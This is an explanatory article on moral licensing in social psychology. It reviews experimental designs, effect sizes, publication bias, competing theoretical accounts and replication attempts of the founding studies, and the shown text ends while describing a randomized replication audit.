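# Moral licensing: when good deeds, guilt and symbolic gestures replace costly moral action

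## What the claim is and how it is tested

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in social psychology in which doing something good leads a person to behave less morally afterwards than they otherwise would have. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, give the example of someone who spends the day volunteering and then drops litter, as if the volunteering had granted a licence. In moral cleansing, which some researchers call moral compensation, a person who has done something bad then does something good, or merely symbolic, to repair their view of themselves as decent. For example, someone might remember treating a friend badly and give money to charity that afternoon. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* uses donations of this kind to illustrate the effect.

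Under both ideas, people keep what *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) calls a "moral balance sheet", with good deeds on one side and lapses on the other. The rival prediction, moral consistency, is that one good act makes further good acts more likely, perhaps because people who have just helped come to see themselves as helpful and want to stay that way. On this view, the volunteer would pick up other people's litter on the way home. Published studies support each pattern, and it is easy to find a common-sense explanation for either one after the fact.

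The most important part of the definition is the phrase "than they would have without it". A volunteer who drops litter every day, whether or not they have volunteered that day, is not showing licensing. To show licensing, a researcher has to know how the same sort of person behaves when no good deed has come first. This is also true outside the laboratory, when people can easily express concern, for instance by signing an open letter about their employer's work, and must then decide whether to do anything harder.

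### The two-act experiment

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from one design, which *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms. Participants first perform, recall or imagine an act. They then get an opportunity to perform a second act, the target behaviour, and the researcher compares the groups on that behaviour.

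Rotella and Barclay (2020), in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 519. They randomly assigned each person to recall and describe one of three kinds of event from the past month: a time when they had felt virtuous or honourable, a neutral event, or a time when they had behaved badly. Generous people might otherwise have gathered in one group, but with random assignment the groups should differ only in what they recalled. Raters who did not know which group a story came from scored the good-act stories as far more cooperative than the neutral ones, and the bad-act stories as less cooperative, which suggests that people had done the recall task.

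Everyone then received an extra 25 cents and could give any part of it to one of three charities. Licensing predicts that the good-act group gives less than the neutral group, and consistency predicts that it gives more. Cleansing predicts that the bad-act group gives more than the neutral group. On average, the good-act group gave 10.2 cents, the neutral group 7.7 and the bad-act group 8.4. The difference between the good-act and neutral groups points to consistency, since a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time if recalling a good act had no effect (p = .015). The bad-act group gave slightly more than the neutral group, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .428). The consistency result is modest evidence at best, because a test across all three groups was not quite significant at the usual threshold of p = .05 and people had only 25 cents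 to give.

Other researchers use the same design with very different acts. Ferguson and colleagues gathered 217 comparisons between a good first act and a control group. Participants actually performed the good act in only 75 of them. In 45 they recalled one, and in 93 they answered a hypothetical question, agreed to do something later or wrote about their own good traits. The target behaviour was something good, such as donating, in 150 comparisons and something bad, such as cheating, in 67, so licensing can mean doing either less good or more harm. About half of the target behaviours were hypothetical. Ferguson and colleagues also left out studies that measured the second act in a later session, because events between sessions could have affected the result. Their figures therefore describe behaviour within a single session and may not apply to what an employee does in the months after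 signing a letter.

In some experiments, participants actually perform both acts. In *Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, young children played games with a puppet, and some of them had the chance to help it. Each child then played another game alone, in which cheating earned a bigger reward. If children license, the helpers should cheat more. If they cleanse, the children who did not help should cheat less than baseline.

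### Why the neutral group matters

Many studies compare a good first act with a bad one and leave out the neutral group. Rotella and Barclay adapted their recall task from one such study, published in 2012 by the psychologists Conway and Peetz. According to Ferguson and colleagues' summary, people in that study who recalled a recent good act gave less to charity than people who recalled a recent bad one. Without a neutral group, the difference could equally be due to licensing, where recalling a good act reduces giving, or cleansing, where recalling a bad act increases it.

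Suppose that the good-act group gives $4 on average and the bad-act group gives $6. What the $2 gap means depends entirely on a number that the two-group study never collects:

| Neutral group would give | Good-act group ($4) | Bad-act group ($6) |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $2 less: licensing | No difference |
| $5 | $1 less: licensing | $1 more: cleansing |
| $4 | No difference | $2 more: cleansing |
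| $3 | $1 more: consistency | $3 more: cleansing |

In the last row, the good deed made people more generous, but a two-group study would still show them giving less than the others. Researchers sometimes call these studies "donut designs" because they lack the middle group.

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) shows why a test of licensing needs a neutral group. In its largest experiment, 940 Americans wrote a short story about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, then said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to a good cause. The unflattering group offered more than the flattering group (p = .044), which would have looked like licensing if there had been no neutral group. But the unflattering group also offered more than the neutral group (p = .020), while the flattering and neutral groups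 did not differ significantly (p = .729). The difference came from the unflattering group, so any real effect was cleansing rather than licensing.

Even the cleansing result warrants some caution, because it appeared for donations but not for the second measure, a hypothetical decision about how long to run a factory's pollution filters. About 44 percent of the participants also ignored the instructions by writing about somebody else or negating the words, although the donation pattern held among those who complied. Blanken and colleagues recommended that licensing studies use a neutral control group.

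### Effect size and publication bias

Cents donated in one experiment and answers cheated on in another do not share a unit. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within the groups vary:

d = (difference between the two averages) ÷ (standard deviation)

The result is an effect size, written d. Hedges' g is a similar measure that corrects for a slight exaggeration in small samples and is interpreted the same way. In Rotella and Barclay's experiment, the good-act group gave about 2.5 cents more than the neutral group, and individual gifts had a standard deviation of about 10 cents, so the difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. They report 0.27. Reviews of licensing usually give positive values to licensing and negative values to consistency, so under that convention the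 result would be −0.27.

An effect of 0.3 is easy to overrate. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group that did the good deed will behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The same average effect could come from everyone behaving a little worse or from a few people behaving much worse.

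Effect sizes also give a rough idea of how much the missing neutral group matters. Rotella and colleagues' meta-analysis, which statistically combined 155 effects from many studies, included 40 that used a bad first act as the control. Those 40 averaged g = 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the effects with a neutral control. If cleansing adds to the gap, we would expect the first average to be larger, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

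A larger distortion comes from publication bias, which means that studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. Small samples make it worse, and the median sample in Ferguson and colleagues' collection was 84 people. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a researcher splits 84 people evenly into two groups. The result will be statistically significant only if the estimate is about 0.43 or higher, which will happen roughly one time in seven. If that one study is published and the other six are not, readers see an effect more than twice its real size. Averaging published studies does not fix this, because the average also leaves out the unpublished ones.

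Rotella and colleagues could partly check for publication bias because 67 of their 155 effects came from unpublished work. The published effects averaged g = 0.26 and the unpublished ones 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unpublished studies may also differ in other ways, such as how well they were run, so publication bias may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap would be hard to explain if studies were published regardless of their results.

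Statisticians can also check for missing studies indirectly. If small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, small studies with weak results are probably missing from the literature, and a regression can estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Different correction methods often give different estimates. Ferguson and colleagues treat their corrected values as a warning that the raw average is too high, rather than as the true effect. A cleaner remedy is the registered report, in which a journal reviews and accepts the methods before anyone collects the data, so that the result cannot influence the decision to publish.

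### When a gesture replaces action

People who are suspicious of open letters and badges suspect that token gestures replace costly action, which is a narrower claim than moral licensing in general. A token gesture is an expression of concern that demands little of the person, such as a signature, a badge, a public statement or an admission of guilt. Costly action serves the cause and requires a real sacrifice of money, effort, career or standing. A gesture replaces costly action when the person would have been more likely to take that action had they not made the gesture. This definition is counterfactual, because it compares what a person did with what the same person would have done in a situation that never arose.

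Imagine a company with 100 employees, 40 of whom sign a letter of protest. Over the following year, 10 of the 40 signers (25 percent) take some costly step, such as turning down a promotion or resigning, as do 6 of the 60 non-signers (10 percent). Signers are two and a half times as likely to act, but this difference doesn't show that signing leads to action, or even that it does no harm.

Now suppose that 14 of the 40 signers would have taken a costly step had they not signed. Signing then reduced the number who acted by four, from 35 to 25 percent of the group. The signers still acted more often than their colleagues, of whom 10 percent took a costly step, because they were more worried to begin with. Their visible 15-point lead is the 25-point gap that would have existed without the letter, minus the 10 points lost by signing.

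If only 4 of the 40 signers would have acted without the letter, the conclusion reverses, because signing added six actions. The observable figures are still 10 out of 40 and 6 out of 60. In a licensing experiment, the neutral group shows how many people would have acted anyway, because random assignment makes it comparable to the group that did the good deed. A researcher could do the same here by offering the letter to a random half of the staff and counting the costly steps in each half. Ordinarily, employees decide for themselves whether to sign, and those who sign already differ from the rest.

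The totals also don't show exactly how many people the letter held back, which could be anywhere from 4 to 14. A net loss of four actions could mean that it held back four people and prompted nobody to act, or that it held back ten and prompted six others to act.

Substitution is also a claim about what happened, not why. Some of those held back may have felt that they had done their share, which would be licensing. Others may have expected the letter to succeed and seen no need to go further, or spent evenings on the letter that they would have used to look for another job. A count of lost actions cannot distinguish between these reasons.

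Judging individuals is even harder, because whether a signer later acted doesn't show whether signing changed what that person did. Of the 30 signers who took no costly step, between 4 and 14 would have taken one if they had not signed, and the rest would have done nothing either way. Of the 10 who did act, anywhere from none to all might have done so without signing.

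## How a good deed might excuse a later lapse

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for how a good deed could lead to worse behaviour. The explanations differ on how the person sees the later act.

In 1990, the psychologist Mordecai Nisan put forward the idea of moral credits, in which people treat their conduct like a bank account, with good deeds as deposits and bad deeds as withdrawals. People who draw on the account know the later act is wrong but feel their earlier good deeds make up for it. As Ferguson and colleagues summarise the idea, a good deed can raise people's view of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can do something bad and still think of themselves as decent.

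In the moral credentials account, a good deed serves as evidence about a person's motives. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, proposed that people use their own record to interpret what they do next. If a later act could have either a shameful or a respectable motive, a good record suggests the respectable one. The act then no longer looks wrong, so the good deed doesn't have to make up for it.

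Suppose a manager has spent a year helping women at his firm win promotion. If he then claims an invented taxi fare on his expenses, he may feel that his record has earned him a small liberty, even though it doesn't make the claim honest. This would be an example of moral credits. He would be relying on moral credentials if he instead promoted a man over an equally qualified woman and told himself that his record ruled out sexism as the reason. The psychologist Daniel Effron, who has worked on both ideas, said in Nautilus' *Why doing good makes it easier to be bad* that with credits, "the bad deeds don't have to be rationalizable".

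### Where the accounts make different predictions

Moral credentials work only if two conditions hold. The later act must be ambiguous, because a good record can favour an innocent interpretation only if there is one. The good deed must also be in the same domain as the later act, because helping women is some evidence of whether a man is sexist but very little evidence of whether he pads his expenses. Moral credits need neither condition, since people can use them to offset any kind of lapse.

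For the manager, this gives four cases:

| | Same domain (treatment of women) | Different domain (expenses) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous act | Promotes a man over an equally qualified woman: both accounts predict licensing | Claims a restaurant bill that was only partly business: only credits predict licensing |
| Plain wrong | Refuses to consider any woman for a post: only credits predict licensing, unless fear of hypocrisy prevents it | Invents a taxi fare: only credits predict licensing |

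The exception for hypocrisy was added later, since early writers on credits did not say when licensing should fail. It draws on *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010), in which participants judged someone else's wrongdoing. They were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by a man who had fought drug use among adolescents, but not by a man who had fought sexual harassment, whose behaviour looked hypocritical. When it was unclear whether the behaviour was harassment, good deeds of either kind made participants judge him less harshly. Only good deeds in the same domain did so by changing what participants thought he had done, which is how credentials should work. Participants were judging others, however, and people may treat themselves differently.

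Credits predict licensing wherever credentials do, so an experiment with an ambiguous act in the same domain cannot show that credentials are responsible. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, suggested two further tests. One is to ask people what they think of the later act. People who have done a good deed will judge the act more favourably if credentials are at work, but if credits are at work, they will judge it as harshly as anyone else and feel freer to commit it.

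Researchers could also check whether the licence runs out. If good deeds earn credits, each lapse uses some up, so people should feel worse about themselves afterwards and be able to commit only a limited number of lapses. The same credentials, however, can excuse any number of acts, as long as each one can be interpreted innocently. This difference matters most when the doubtful conduct is continuous, as a job is, because only someone relying on credits would eventually have to do more good to keep going.

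Merritt and colleagues thought that both processes probably exist and can operate together, but few experiments have separated them. Ferguson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found only one study that deliberately varied how ambiguous people's own later behaviour was, and none that varied both ambiguity and domain.

### Rejecting sexism, then preferring a man

Researchers who repeated several of the original experiments mostly found much smaller effects or none, so the early results are best treated as unconfirmed claims.

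Monin and Miller began with 202 Princeton undergraduates. One group judged whether five statements about women, such as "Most women are not really smart", were right or wrong. Another group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which makes them harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. The "most" group rejected 4.15 statements on average and the "some" group 2.49, so the "most" group had more reason to feel they had shown they were not sexist.

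All the students then imagined that they managed a small cement company and needed someone to negotiate with foremen on building sites. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither and higher numbers favoured men. The "most" group averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 in the "some" group and 4.5 among students who had seen no statements.

The whole effect came from the men, who averaged 5.1 in the "most" group and 4.4 and 4.6 in the others. Women's answers barely differed between groups. Monin and Miller had not predicted this, and suggested that the statements had insulted the women rather than reassured them. To check whether merely reading sexist statements had made sexism seem more acceptable, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were instead of accepting or rejecting them. These men showed no such effect.

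The next experiment replaced the statements with a choice. Each of 132 students picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. Monin and Miller made one applicant clearly the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious university. This applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others, while the other four were always white men. Students then answered either the cement question or a question about whether a new post in a rural police force suited one ethnicity better. A Black officer had recently quit that force over hostile treatment by colleagues.

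Students whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer than students who had just chosen a white man (4.8 compared with 4.4). The effect was about the same for sexism and racism, and this time it appeared in women as well as men. It does not seem to come from taking turns, with students feeling they owed the next job to a man after choosing a woman, because the comparison group did not go on to favour women or Black officers after choosing a white man.

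In a third experiment, with only 30 students, the effect was just as large when a different experimenter, who had not seen the first choice, collected the second answer. Monin and Miller took this to mean that the students were partly reassuring themselves, not only protecting their reputations.

The second answer may not have been a lapse at all. The scenarios gave people a respectable reason to prefer a man or a white officer, and someone worried about how a Black recruit would be treated might have given the same answer. Monin and Miller accepted that credentials could free well-meaning people to speak honestly as well as give cover to bigots. They measured how willing people were to voice a preference that looked suspicious, and the average answer of 4.8 was less than one step from neutral.

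The students had also done very little to earn their credentials. Turning down the best applicant would have been self-defeating, so choosing her revealed almost nothing about their attitudes to women. Monin and Miller pointed this out themselves and compared it to tokenism, in which an organisation advertises its few minority employees as proof that it is egalitarian. If people weighed evidence about themselves sensibly, such a choice should not have affected what they did later. The credentials account therefore works only if people greatly overrate weak evidence of their own virtue.

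Monin and Miller also expected licensing to have a limit. They suggested that if the second question had been more plainly about prejudice, the first answer might have led people to give a consistent second one, because they could not have explained away a sexist reply. They did not test for this moral consistency effect.

### Endorsing Obama

*Endorsing Obama licenses favoring Whites* (Effron, Cameron and Monin, 2009) replaced the hiring choice with a statement of political support. Of the first acts in the founding experiments, this one is the most like a token gesture, because participants only circled a picture on a survey, which required no sacrifice and helped nobody.

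In February 2008, Effron and colleagues recruited 99 students in campus eateries in exchange for candy. The students circled the candidate they would vote for in a presidential contest between Barack Obama and John McCain, and answered the question about the police force. Some circled a candidate first, and others answered the police question first. The researchers then excluded 15 students who had endorsed McCain, which left 84.

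All of the remaining students supported Obama, and the groups differed only in whether they said so before or after the police question. The experiment therefore separates the effect of stating a position from the effect of holding it, which surveys of people who sign petitions or wear badges cannot do.

Students rated whether the job suited a Black or a white officer better, on a scale from −3 (much better for a Black officer) to +3 (much better for a white officer). Those who had already endorsed Obama averaged 0.55, and the others averaged 0.17. The difference of 0.38 points was just significant (p = .04, d = 0.45), and both averages were close to neutral.

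This result had at least two other possible explanations. Supporting any Democrat might have had the same effect, or a picture of Obama might have brought racial stereotypes to mind. In July, Effron and colleagues tested both possibilities with new students, 62 of whom remained in the analysis. One group chose between Obama and McCain as before. A second group said whom they would have supported in 2004, when the Democratic candidate was John Kerry, who is white. The third group saw pictures of Obama and McCain and circled the younger man, so they circled Obama without endorsing him.

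The students who had endorsed Obama averaged 0.50, compared with −0.05 for those who had endorsed Kerry and −0.15 for those who had only picked out the younger man. A planned comparison between the Obama endorsers and everyone else was significant (p = .02), although the overall test across the three groups fell just short of significance (p = .065). If the result is right, the effect depended on what the gesture meant, since those who only picked out the younger man made the same mark on the page and didn't show it.

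In the final experiment, run in August, participants endorsed either Obama or Kerry and then divided an imaginary $100,000 of public funds between two neighbourhood organisations that fought poverty, one in a mostly white area and one in a mostly Black area. The organisation in the Black area had just received a large private gift, which gave people a respectable reason to favour the one in the white area. Participants also completed the Modern Racism Scale, a standard questionnaire about prejudice against Black Americans. The analysis covered 55 people.

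Endorsing Obama had no significant effect on how they divided the money overall. Its effect depended on their prejudice scores:

| Score on the Modern Racism Scale | Estimated effect of endorsing Obama rather than Kerry |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | $16,478 more to the white organisation (p = .02) |
| Average | $2,555 more to the white organisation (not significant) |
| One standard deviation below average | $11,368 more to the Black organisation (p = .07) |

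The endorsement may therefore have increased support for Black people among the least prejudiced participants, although that result is weak. Effron and colleagues suggested that the endorsement made both groups more comfortable acting on attitudes they already held. This does not fit easily with an earlier finding by Monin and Miller, who gave their police question to 191 students after measuring their motives for avoiding prejudice. The credentials effect was about the same whatever those motives were. The two studies' questionnaires measure different things, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but it remains unclear who is most likely to show the effect.

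Effron and colleagues attributed their results to moral credentials, and the ease of the first act gives this some support. Merritt and colleagues describe moral credits as covering bad deeds of roughly the same size as the good ones, so circling a picture should excuse only a small lapse. A statement can count as evidence of character even if it takes no effort. But nobody asked the students whether they thought their answer to the police question was wrong, which would be the best way to tell the two accounts apart.

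A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether gestures replace costly action, because it did not measure whether people who endorsed Obama then made fewer sacrifices for his campaign or for racial equality. Two of the experiments measured another opinion on a survey, and the third measured how people divided imaginary public money. At most, these results could show that a statement of principle that requires no sacrifice makes some people more relaxed about a doubtful opinion or decision a few minutes later. Effron and colleagues pointed out that voters do something similar on election day, when they choose a president and then vote on local candidates and spending, but the study did not examine actual ballots.

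### Flattering words and green shopping

In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) suggested that people balance their sense of moral worth against the sacrifices that doing good requires, and stop making those sacrifices once they feel moral enough. Iliev reasoned in Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance* that nobody could function if they put all their time and money into doing good, so everyone has to make trade-offs.

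In the first experiment, 46 people believed they were taking part in a handwriting study. They copied out nine words and used them in a short story about themselves. One group had flattering words such as "fair" and "kind", another had unflattering words such as "selfish" and "mean", and a third had neutral words. Later they could give money to charity. The people with flattering words gave one fifth as much as those with unflattering ones.

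That figure compares the two extremes, so some or all of the gap could come from cleansing. The experiment also had a neutral group, and *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports that the flattering group gave less than the neutral group by d = 0.62. With only 14 to 17 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 1.35, so the data were compatible with anything from no licensing to a very large effect. A later experiment in the same paper, on running a factory's pollution filters, was similarly imprecise, with d = 0.59 and an interval from −0.12 to 1.30.

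Another experiment tested whether the words alone had caused the difference. Some participants wrote about themselves and others about someone they knew. Those who wrote about someone else donated similar amounts whether the words were flattering or unflattering, which suggests that the words mattered only when they changed how people saw themselves.

Although Sachdeva and colleagues described a balance, credentials could explain these results too. Someone who has just written about how kind they are may feel that keeping their money is no longer selfish. Giving less to charity is also a fairly ambiguous wrong, because people generally judge failing to do good less harshly than doing harm. Merritt and colleagues concluded in 2010 that most published data fitted both accounts.

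The effect of green shopping is harder to explain through credentials. In Mazar and Zhong's *Do green products make us better people?* (2010), participants chose from either mostly environmentally friendly products, such as energy-efficient light bulbs, or mostly conventional ones. They then did a task in which they could win money by deliberately giving wrong answers, and paid themselves from the experimenter's cash. Those who had shopped from the mostly green selection gave more false answers and took more money than they had won.

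Of the founding studies, this one gives the clearest support for credits. The later act, taking someone else's money, was plainly wrong and in a different domain from the good deed, buying an efficient light bulb. Only credits predict licensing in such a case, because the purchase does not make the theft look innocent. The study also avoids the problem of a missing neutral group, since its comparison is ordinary shopping, which is not a bad deed.

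Mazar and Zhong found that just looking at green products had the opposite effect, making people more generous than looking at conventional ones did. This fits the idea that people have to do something before they can claim credit for it. In National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat*, Sachdeva suggested that good acts such as recycling also lose their power to license as they become habits and feel less demanding. If so, the least demanding gestures should earn the least credit. But other researchers reported licensing in people who had done no good deed.

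### Licensing without a good deed

Some of these experiments used good deeds that people only intended to do. Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, ran four studies in which some participants expected to do something good later, such as donate blood or take part in a fundraiser. These participants were more likely to make a racially biased decision or express racially biased attitudes in the meantime. The researchers wrote that people "gain moral credits for actions they anticipate doing" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*). In the bank account analogy, these credits are an overdraft that people may never repay, since nothing forces them to carry out the good deed.

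Merely imagining a good deed may also excuse a later lapse. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which the marketing researchers Khan and Dhar paid people $2 to imagine doing various things. Those who imagined agreeing to spend a few hours helping another student then gave less of the $2 to charity than those who had imagined nothing generous. In another of Khan and Dhar's studies, people who imagined doing something altruistic were more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over something practical, such as a vacuum cleaner. They also rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and these higher self-ratings statistically accounted for part of their preference for luxury.

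In another experiment in the same review, Tanner and Carlson asked people how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world, and then how likely they were to do so in reality. Their realistic estimates were much lower than those of people asked only about reality. Merritt and colleagues count this as licensing by good intentions, but a simpler explanation is that people may just have become more honest after giving their ideal answer. The ideal-world estimates were about as high as the realistic estimates of people asked only about reality, so most people seem to give their ideal answer unless they have already had a chance to give it. The experiment did not measure whether anyone actually gave less blood.

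People may even take credit for bad things they did not do. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments with white participants who had completed a task that either did or did not offer a racist option. Those who could point to a racist option they had passed up felt they had shown more virtue, and later expressed stronger preferences for white people over Black people in hiring and dividing money. *The immoral road not taken*, Effron's doctoral dissertation on the same idea, reports that the effect on hiring appeared among participants with relatively prejudiced attitudes, which resembles the pattern in the Obama study.

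Participants also appeared to invent temptations they could claim to have resisted. When the researchers made them worry that they might be racist, they remembered the earlier task as offering more racist options than it had, and overestimated how many Black people they had encountered in it. If people can rewrite their memories in this way, almost anyone can find a licence when they need one, because they could always have done something worse.

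Effron, Monin and Miller (2013), in *The unhealthy road not taken*, found a similar effect in dieters and followed them for longer than most licensing researchers do. Dieters who thought about unhealthy things they could have done, but had not, expressed weaker intentions to pursue their weight-loss goals, and a week later they reported having done less toward them. This suggests the effect can outlast a single session, although the evidence is self-reported and breaking a diet is not a moral failing in the ordinary sense.

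Five years after Merritt and colleagues' review, Effron and Conway (2015) wrote in *When virtue leads to villainy* that planning to do good, reflecting on forgone bad deeds, or watching members of one's own group do good could be enough for licensing. An account this broad is difficult to test. If plans, fantasies, resisted temptations and group members' good deeds can all provide a licence, then people in the neutral comparison group probably have one too, and researchers can explain nearly any lapse after the fact.

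People may also seek a licence because they expect to need one. Merritt and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which participants saw a Black and a white job applicant and knew they would have to choose between them the next day. In the meantime, they judged whether ambiguous incidents were racist, such as a police officer stopping a Black man who matched a suspect's description. When the white applicant was better qualified, participants called more of the incidents racist, apparently to establish their racial sensitivity before turning the Black applicant down. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) reported similar behaviour in people about to take a test that might reveal racial bias.

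In such cases the person already intends the doubtful act when they make the gesture. The gesture may make them more comfortable with the act without making them more likely to do it, in which case it has not replaced any moral action. To find out, researchers would have to stop some people from making the gesture and see whether they went ahead with the act anyway.

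## Whether the licensing effect replicates

Since 2014, researchers have repeated several of the founding licensing experiments with much larger samples. One project found a licensing effect about a third as large as the original. The others found no effect, or found that people behaved better after a good act than without one. In the broadest test, an American team repeated studies chosen at random from the literature, and only one of its 25 results showed clear licensing.

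Some of these failed replications are more informative than others. A replication that finds nothing counts against the effect only if it had enough participants to probably detect a real effect.

### How many people a test needs

The probability that an experiment will detect a real effect is called its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To compare two equal groups at the usual threshold of p = .05, they need roughly

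people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true effect. The 15.7 comes from two requirements. For a result to be significant, the difference between the groups must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Together these make 2.8, whose square is about 7.85, and the formula doubles this because chance affects both groups.

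Because the formula squares d, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Where an effect of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 21 | A very large effect, for comparison |
| 0.62 | 41 | The original flattering-words experiment |
| 0.42 | 89 | Monin and Miller's first experiment |
| 0.31 | 163 | The average of the literature in 2015 |
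| 0.15 | 698 | The largest single replication |

The original flattering-words experiment had roughly 15 people per group. An experiment of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is at least about 1.02. It would detect an effect size of 0.31 about one time in eight.

### Repeating the founding experiments

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the flattering-words experiments with the original questionnaires. In the first attempt, 105 students at a Dutch university wrote their stories in a laboratory and then said how much they would give to a good cause. In the second, 150 students decided how long to run the imaginary factory's pollution filters. Each attempt had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but neither found a significant difference between groups. The third attempt was the experiment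 with 940 Americans, in which unflattering stories raised donations but flattering ones did not lower them. Averaging the two original experiments with the three replications gave a licensing effect of d = 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

One possible explanation is that the writing task did not work. In the first two attempts, about half the students wrote about someone else or negated the words, for instance by denying that they were caring. But the students who wrote about their own good traits still did not differ significantly from the neutral group. The researchers concluded that this task is unlikely to produce licensing, which leaves open whether a real good deed would.

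The third attempt also differed from the original in that it took place online and asked people to give away a bonus they might win rather than their own money. The first two took place in a laboratory with paper questionnaires, so running the study online cannot explain all three failures. Sample size is a more serious limit, because even the third attempt, with a little over 300 people per group, had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. The replications are therefore strong evidence against an effect of the original size, but weak evidence against a small one.

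The best evidence for a small effect comes from Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*. They ran ten experiments with students at 20 American and Canadian universities and with an online sample, mainly to test whether results change over a semester. One experiment repeated Monin and Miller's first study, in which rejecting sexist statements appeared to make men more willing to say that a job suited a man. The replication had 3,134 participants, compared with 202 in the original, and Monin was among the researchers who advised on the project's design.

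Ebersole and colleagues planned to test whether the effect differed between men and women, as it had in the original experiment. They found no such difference (p = .985). After seeing the results, they added a simpler comparison of everyone in the two groups, which showed licensing (p < .001). The effect was small. Gaining credentials explained about 4.3 percent of the variation in people's answers in the original experiment (d = 0.42) and 0.5 percent in the replication, which Kuper and Bott (2019) give as d = 0.15 in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*

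Researchers added this test after seeing the data, but it deserves less suspicion than such tests normally do because Monin and Miller had originally predicted an effect in everyone. *An open review of Many Labs 3* suggests that the original study was too small and that the difference it found between the sexes may have been due to chance.

The effect was significant in only about one in seven of the separate samples, which is roughly what would happen if it were the same size at every university. The university samples averaged 135 people, and an effect of 0.15 would be significant in about one in seven samples of that size.

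*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment, in which people first choose among five job applicants. It was a registered report, and reviewers examined the plan over three rounds, according to the published review record, *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023).

The analysis covered 932 Americans recruited online. When participants judged whether a job suited one ethnicity better, the effect of having credentials was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom the researchers excluded). When the question was about men and women, the effect was between −0.50 and −0.38. People with credentials showed less of the preference that might suggest prejudice than people without them, which is moral consistency. This effect was more than twice as large as the licensing effect in Many Labs 3.

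The two large replications of Monin and Miller's paper therefore got different results for sexism. This may be because the first act differed. People rejected sexist statements in one study and chose an applicant in the other. Attitudes may also have changed in the nine or so years between the studies. Neither study was designed to test these explanations.

Xiao and colleagues also found no evidence that credentials from a different domain worked less well than credentials from the same one. The credentials account predicts a difference, but this result is limited evidence against it because the study found no consistent licensing effect for the domain to strengthen or weaken. One reviewer had also warned that the study did not have high power for its additional questions. Another, Ethan Meyers, objected that the original experiment had not properly tested the credentials account, because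 it measured what people preferred and not how they interpreted their preference.

The green shopping experiment has also failed to replicate. According to Kuper and Bott, the original experiment on cheating had 81 participants and an effect of about 0.53. Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová (2019), in *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, ran one close replication and two looser ones, with 1,274 people in total. Each used a different task in which people could cheat for money, and green shopping did not increase cheating in any of them. These results also matter for the theory, because the original experiment was the clearest evidence for moral credits among the founding studies. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports a preregistered replication in which licensing also failed to appear when both acts were environmental.

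Rotella and Barclay's participants gave more after recalling a good act than after recalling a neutral event. The researchers had expected licensing to be weaker among people who generally prefer to cooperate, but that preference made no difference. They suspected that online experiments are unlikely to produce licensing, and Rotella and colleagues later argued that the effect depends on people being observed.

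### A random sample of the literature

Researchers who choose a study to replicate may pick a famous one, or one they already doubt, so a list of failed replications may not represent the field. To avoid this, Donnelly and colleagues drew studies at random, in what they call an empirical audit. They started with 224 articles that appeared in a 2015 meta-analysis or a 2016 review of licensing, or that cited the meta-analysis. Two people examined each article and kept experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online. This left about 110 studies from 53 papers.

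The team then put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 doctoral students in a seminar on open science at the University of California, Berkeley. If a paper contained several suitable studies, they picked one at random. They replaced studies that proved impractical, for instance because the paper gave too little detail, so the final selection was not perfectly random.

Each student replicated one study, and a second student tested the survey and checked the analysis. The students asked the original researchers for any materials that were not public, and registered their methods and analyses in advance. They used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, following a rule that the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015. If there is no effect, a replication of that size has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out any effect large enough for the original study to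 have had a reasonable chance of finding it.

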